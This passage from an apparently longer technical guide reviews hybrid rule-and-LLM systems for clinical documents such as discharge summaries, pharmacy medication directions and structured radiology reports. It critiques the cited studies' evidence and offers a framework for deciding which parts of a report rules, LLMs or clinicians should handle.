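Rules can also choose which parts of a long record the LLM sees. Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025) describe such a system for discharge summaries in *LCDS*. They used text similarity on 500 hospital records with summaries by doctors to work out where the information in each part of a summary usually came from. For example, if chemotherapy details came from one field for two patients out of three and from another for the third, the software looks in the more common field first and uses the other only if the first is missing.

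Each part of the summary also has its own instructions, which doctors can edit. These cover five kinds of task: extracting a fact, summarising, judging a result against a standard, inferring something such as the course of a disease, and applying medical knowledge to give advice. After the model writes the summary, GPT-4o links each sentence to the sentences in the record that support it, so a reviewer can click on a summary sentence to see its source.

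Yuan and colleagues tested LCDS on 150 records, ten from each of 15 departments. Medical experts scored the summaries out of 100 for accuracy, completeness, standardisation and practicality.

| System | Experts' score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o within LCDS | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B within LCDS | 79.5 |

The larger gain came from replacing GPT-4o with a small model trained for the task. Nobody tested that model without LCDS, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed to its score. Yuan and colleagues also say that LCDS greatly reduces hallucinations, but they don't report a count.

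The "logic" in LCDS is weaker than the name suggests, because although code chooses the source fields, GPT-4o turns the doctors' rules into a prompt, and a model can fail to follow a prompt. The choice of fields can also cause errors. Suppose a hospital paused the invented patient's metformin and mentioned this only in a letter. The software usually takes doses from the medication list, and since that list isn't empty, it would send the LLM the old dose without the letter.

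### An LLM extracts facts and a template prints them

In the opposite arrangement, an LLM reads text or a transcript and fills in named fields, and a template uses them to print approved sentences. The template cannot add unapproved diagnoses or advice, but a wrong value appears in the same wording as a correct one.

Suppose the invented patient says during a recorded visit, "I think penicillin gave me a rash as a child, or that may have been my sister." The LLM puts "penicillin" in the allergy field, and rule 5 prints "Allergies: penicillin," just as it would if a specialist had confirmed the allergy. An LLM writing freely might have kept the "I think".

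One precaution is to make the LLM supply a quotation with each value. Handschuh and colleagues have software check that the quotation is in the source and that the value is in the quotation. This catches a drug nobody mentioned, but it would miss a wrong entry of "penicillin", because the patient did say the word. They also insist on recording a failed model call separately from an unknown answer. Otherwise a call that timed out could leave the field empty, and the letter would say "Allergy status not recorded" even though the patient had just named an allergy.

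Current models still make extraction errors on difficult material, and a template would reproduce those errors in grammatical sentences. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 on 200 real Indian outpatient prescriptions. All four were 20 to 29 percentage points less accurate on the table of medicines than on the rest of the sheet, and all four fabricated content. Most of the fabrications in the most dangerous category came from gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs rather than from misreading.

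### Medication directions at Amazon Pharmacy

The best evidence for this design comes from *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It describes MEDIC, a system that rewrites prescribers' directions in standard form for Amazon Pharmacy. Hundreds of rules first clean up abbreviations and jargon. DistilBERT, a small language model from before ChatGPT, then labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Finally, rules assemble these parts into a sentence like "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain."

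MEDIC stops without suggesting anything if one of five checks fails:

- A part conflicts with the medicine catalogue, as when the direction is to "apply" a tablet.
- A part has more than one value.
- There is a dose but no verb.
- There is no frequency.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

These checks stopped MEDIC in about 20% of cases. The researchers tested MEDIC on 1,200 prescriptions against Claude 2.1 and T5, an older language model that they had trained on 1.5 million directions. They counted near-misses, which are suggestions that a pharmacist would have had to send back for correction. T5 produced 1.51 times as many as MEDIC, and the best version of Claude 2.1 produced 4.38 times as many.

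However, on the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, T5 produced 0.58 times as many near-misses as MEDIC. MEDIC did better overall because it made no suggestion in the hard cases, where T5 made roughly 60% of its errors. The best system in this test would probably have used MEDIC's checks to determine when to use T5. The study therefore supports using rules to stop a model more strongly than it supports using them to write the sentence.

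Amazon then used MEDIC in its live pharmacy, where near-misses involving directions fell by 33%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. MEDIC replaced a system that also combined rules and machine learning, so the figure does not compare a hybrid with a person or with an LLM alone. MEDIC could also flag differences between the prescriber's direction and what a technician typed. It caught 95.1% of 795 past errors, but Pais and colleagues acknowledge that it performed differently in live use.

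The catalogue also creates a risk. If a direction lacks a route and the catalogue lists one, MEDIC adds it. "By mouth" will usually be right, but readers of the finished sentence cannot tell that it came from the catalogue rather than the prescriber. A hospital could mark such additions for the pharmacist.

Later accounts of similar systems come mainly from companies. AWS's *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI* describes a wider system at the same pharmacy but gives no error rates. In May 2026, Chain Drug Review's *CVS Health honored for technology that improves medication safety and patient care* described a system in which LLMs interpret prescribers' directions and separate software calculates how long the supply will last. This division is sensible because the calculation follows a fixed rule, so 60 tablets at two a day always last 30 days.

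### Turning free-text radiology reports into structured ones

Radiologists have tested the same design on a much larger scale. An LLM reads an ordinary report, chooses a template and sorts the findings into its fields. *Large language models for structured reporting in radiology* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten early studies. In the best known, from 2023, GPT-4 chose the right template for all 170 reports and filled it in without error, but radiologists had invented the reports for the test. Other researchers tested GPT-4 on 277 real Japanese reports of image-guided procedures. It did well on most sections but fabricated content in the "plan" section of 27% of the reports.

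*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues, October 2026) describes a far harder test. The team used gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable model, to convert 2.1 million German reports from a Munich hospital. The model ran on the hospital's own hardware and had to choose among 150 templates without human supervision. At each step, the software let it pick only from a list of valid options, which included "none of the listed options".

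In a random sample of 914 reports, the model chose exactly the same templates as radiologists for 74.4%. It matched them for 83.0% of reports on one part of the body but only 29.7% of reports on several. Choosing the wrong template is a new kind of error for a hybrid system, because the report can omit a finding if the template has no field for it. For example, a letter about the invented patient would omit eGFR if an LLM chose a "blood sugar" template with no line for it.

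The content was more accurate. Trainee radiologists corrected 920 X-ray and CT reports and left 88.7% of the fields unchanged. They found unsupported content in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. Both results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the trainees corrected only reports whose template they had already judged appropriate, and the unchanged fields include those correctly marked "not mentioned". The trainees also started from the model's output, so automation bias may have led them to miss errors. Only 7.6% of X-ray reports and 25.6% of CT reports needed no edits, though many edits may have been trivial.

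Among the 100 reports that the trainees' corrections changed most, the main fault was incomplete copying in 63 and fabrication in four. Puttkammer and colleagues consider omissions the easier problem because a missing finding leaves a visibly empty field. This holds for a reviewer who has the original report open, but a doctor who has only the structured version cannot tell whether "not mentioned" means that the radiologist said nothing about a finding or that the model missed it.

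Readers seem to like the resulting reports. In *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* (Busch, Marka and colleagues, 2026), 66 people, mostly radiologists and medical students, rated five invented cancer reports and, at least four weeks later, versions that Llama 4 Scout had structured. The structured versions scored higher on 11 of 12 questions, especially for ease of finding information. But the eight oncologists, who would use such reports to plan treatment, showed no significant preference. Radiologists had checked every structured report beforehand, so the study tested the layout and not the model's accuracy.

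### An LLM drafts the template and experts approve it

The model can run before any patient's data arrives, as the LLM that wrote rules for Warczyński and colleagues did. For the diabetes letter, it could read several hundred old letters and propose sentences and conditions. The doctors would correct and approve these, so they would have read every sentence that could appear in a patient's letter.

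The draft can repeat faults in its examples. If the clinic's old letters included "No known allergies" whenever the allergy field was empty, the LLM could include that rule in the draft, and doctors who had seen the phrase for years might approve it. The draft also has to be short enough for the doctors to read in full.

*TEMPLAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to radiology. Its system, Templar, splits reports into small observations, sorts them by body part and groups similar ones. Each group becomes a field with a name, a type and a list of possible values. LLM agents arrange the fields into a template, correct inconsistent units and add notes from medical literature. They then test the template on sample reports to see which details it loses. If "a 2.1-cm spiculated lesion in the right upper lobe" is recorded only as "present", the system adds an instruction to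 keep the size, shape and location.

The researchers tested Templar on four collections of CT and PET/CT reports and compared it with an earlier template-building system called ASTAR and nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, Templar's templates had a field for 84% of the clinical concepts in new reports, compared with 81% for ASTAR's. Its advantage was larger when a model had to rebuild the original report from the filled-in template. Templar scored 0.80 for text similarity on this test, and the best competitor scored 0.59. Experts rated Templar's templates highest on three of the four collections.

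Even with fields for 84% of concepts, about one in six has no place in the template, and in one collection of abdominal CT reports nearly one in three had none. Templar also drops fields that too few observations support. This keeps the template short, but it may leave no field for a rare finding, which can be the most important one in a report.

Templates also did not always transfer well between collections. One built from that abdominal CT collection covered only 44% of the concepts in another, while a template built from the second collection's own reports covered about 90%. A hospital should therefore check another hospital's template against its own reports before adopting it. Hu and colleagues warn that their results do not establish clinical safety, and that any clinical use needs separate validation and oversight by clinicians.

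### Rules check an LLM's draft

Fixed rules can also be applied after the LLM has written the whole letter, with software comparing it with the record before anyone sees it. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes such a checker for clinical trial reports. If a table gives 12 of 48 patients as 20%, the software calculates 25% and flags the mistake. An LLM can suggest other things to examine, but only a fixed check or a person can confirm an error. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) combines this design with an earlier one. Code supplies the patient's measurements, an LLM writes the text, and fixed safety rules check it before a clinician sees it.

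Unlike the automated fact checkers in the previous section, a fixed rule gives the same result every time, but it checks only for errors its developer anticipated. Suppose the clinic has one rule that blocks "No known allergies" in the diabetes letter if the allergy field is empty, and another that blocks any number that is not in the record.

| LLM's sentence | Result | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
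| "No known allergies." | Blocked | Yes |
| "The patient has no drug allergies." | Passed, because the phrase is different | No |
| "eGFR has risen to 52 from 61." | Passed, because both numbers are in the record | No |
| "HbA1c has risen by 0.7 percentage points." | Blocked, because 0.7 is not in the record | No |

Adding phrases to the list helps, but an LLM can word the same false statement in more ways than a list can cover. It is safer to have rule 5 print the allergy line than to have the LLM write it.

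The software also needs something to do when it blocks a letter. It can ask the LLM to try again, with a limit on the number of attempts, and then fall back on the plain template letter. Retrying does not remove every error. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a false allergy statement, the rule catches 80% of those and it never blocks a good draft. Then 90% of drafts pass because they are sound and 2% pass although they are false. If the software retries until a draft passes, the share of false letters is

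2 / (90 + 2) = 2.2%.

That is much better than 10%, but a doctor who sees "all checks passed" may read the letter less carefully and miss the error.

### Assigning each part of a report

A clinic can use different designs for different parts of a report. To choose them, it can list the statements the report should contain and ask four questions about each.

1. Is the input structured? If the fact is already in a named field, a rule can copy it. If it is in speech or free text, an LLM or a person has to extract it.
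2. Is the rule stable? The doctors should be able to write it down, agree on it and expect it to hold for most patients next year. "Report a fall in eGFR of 5 or more" qualifies. "Mention whatever seems important" does not.
3. Can anyone check the output? Software can check a subtraction. A clinician can check an allergy against a recording, but only with the recording and enough time.
4. What would a mistake cost? A clumsy sentence wastes a few seconds, while a wrong dose can injure the patient.

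If the input is structured and the rule is stable, a rule should do the job, whatever a mistake would cost. If either answer is no, an LLM can do it, provided that someone can check the result or a mistake would do little harm. A statement that is hard to check and dangerous to get wrong should stay with a clinician. For the invented patient, this gives:

| Part of the report | Structured input? | Stable rule? | Who can check it? | Cost of a mistake | Assignment |
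| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in eGFR | Yes | Yes | Software | High | Rule |
| Request for a dose review | Yes | Yes, until guidance changes | Software | High | Rule, which doctors re-approve every year |
| Missing potassium result | Yes | Yes | Software | High | Rule |
| Allergy mentioned during a visit | No | No | Clinician with the recording | High | LLM extracts it with a quotation, clinician confirms it, template prints it |
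| Patient's account of symptoms | No | No | Clinician who was there | Medium | LLM drafts, clinician reviews |
| Explanation of HbA1c for the patient | Not needed, as the text is the same for everyone | Yes | Doctors, once | Low | LLM drafts, doctors approve, template prints |
| Linking phrases between results | Yes | No | Clinician | Usually low, but a phrase can imply a false cause | LLM with review, or none |
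| What to do about metformin before the review | Partly | No | Doctor | High | Doctor |

The second question is often the hardest. For example, the Mayo Clinic's pathologists chose to leave some abnormal results out of their reports. An LLM could learn such choices from old reports, while a rule could ensure that rare and dangerous results were always included.

The clinic should then test the hybrid against simpler systems on the same records, because each connection between the rules and the model costs money to build and maintain. In some of Handschuh and colleagues' measurements, a model alone matched or outperformed the hybrid. For the diabetes letter to the family doctor, the template alone could easily do best, since in the table the LLM writes only the linking phrases.
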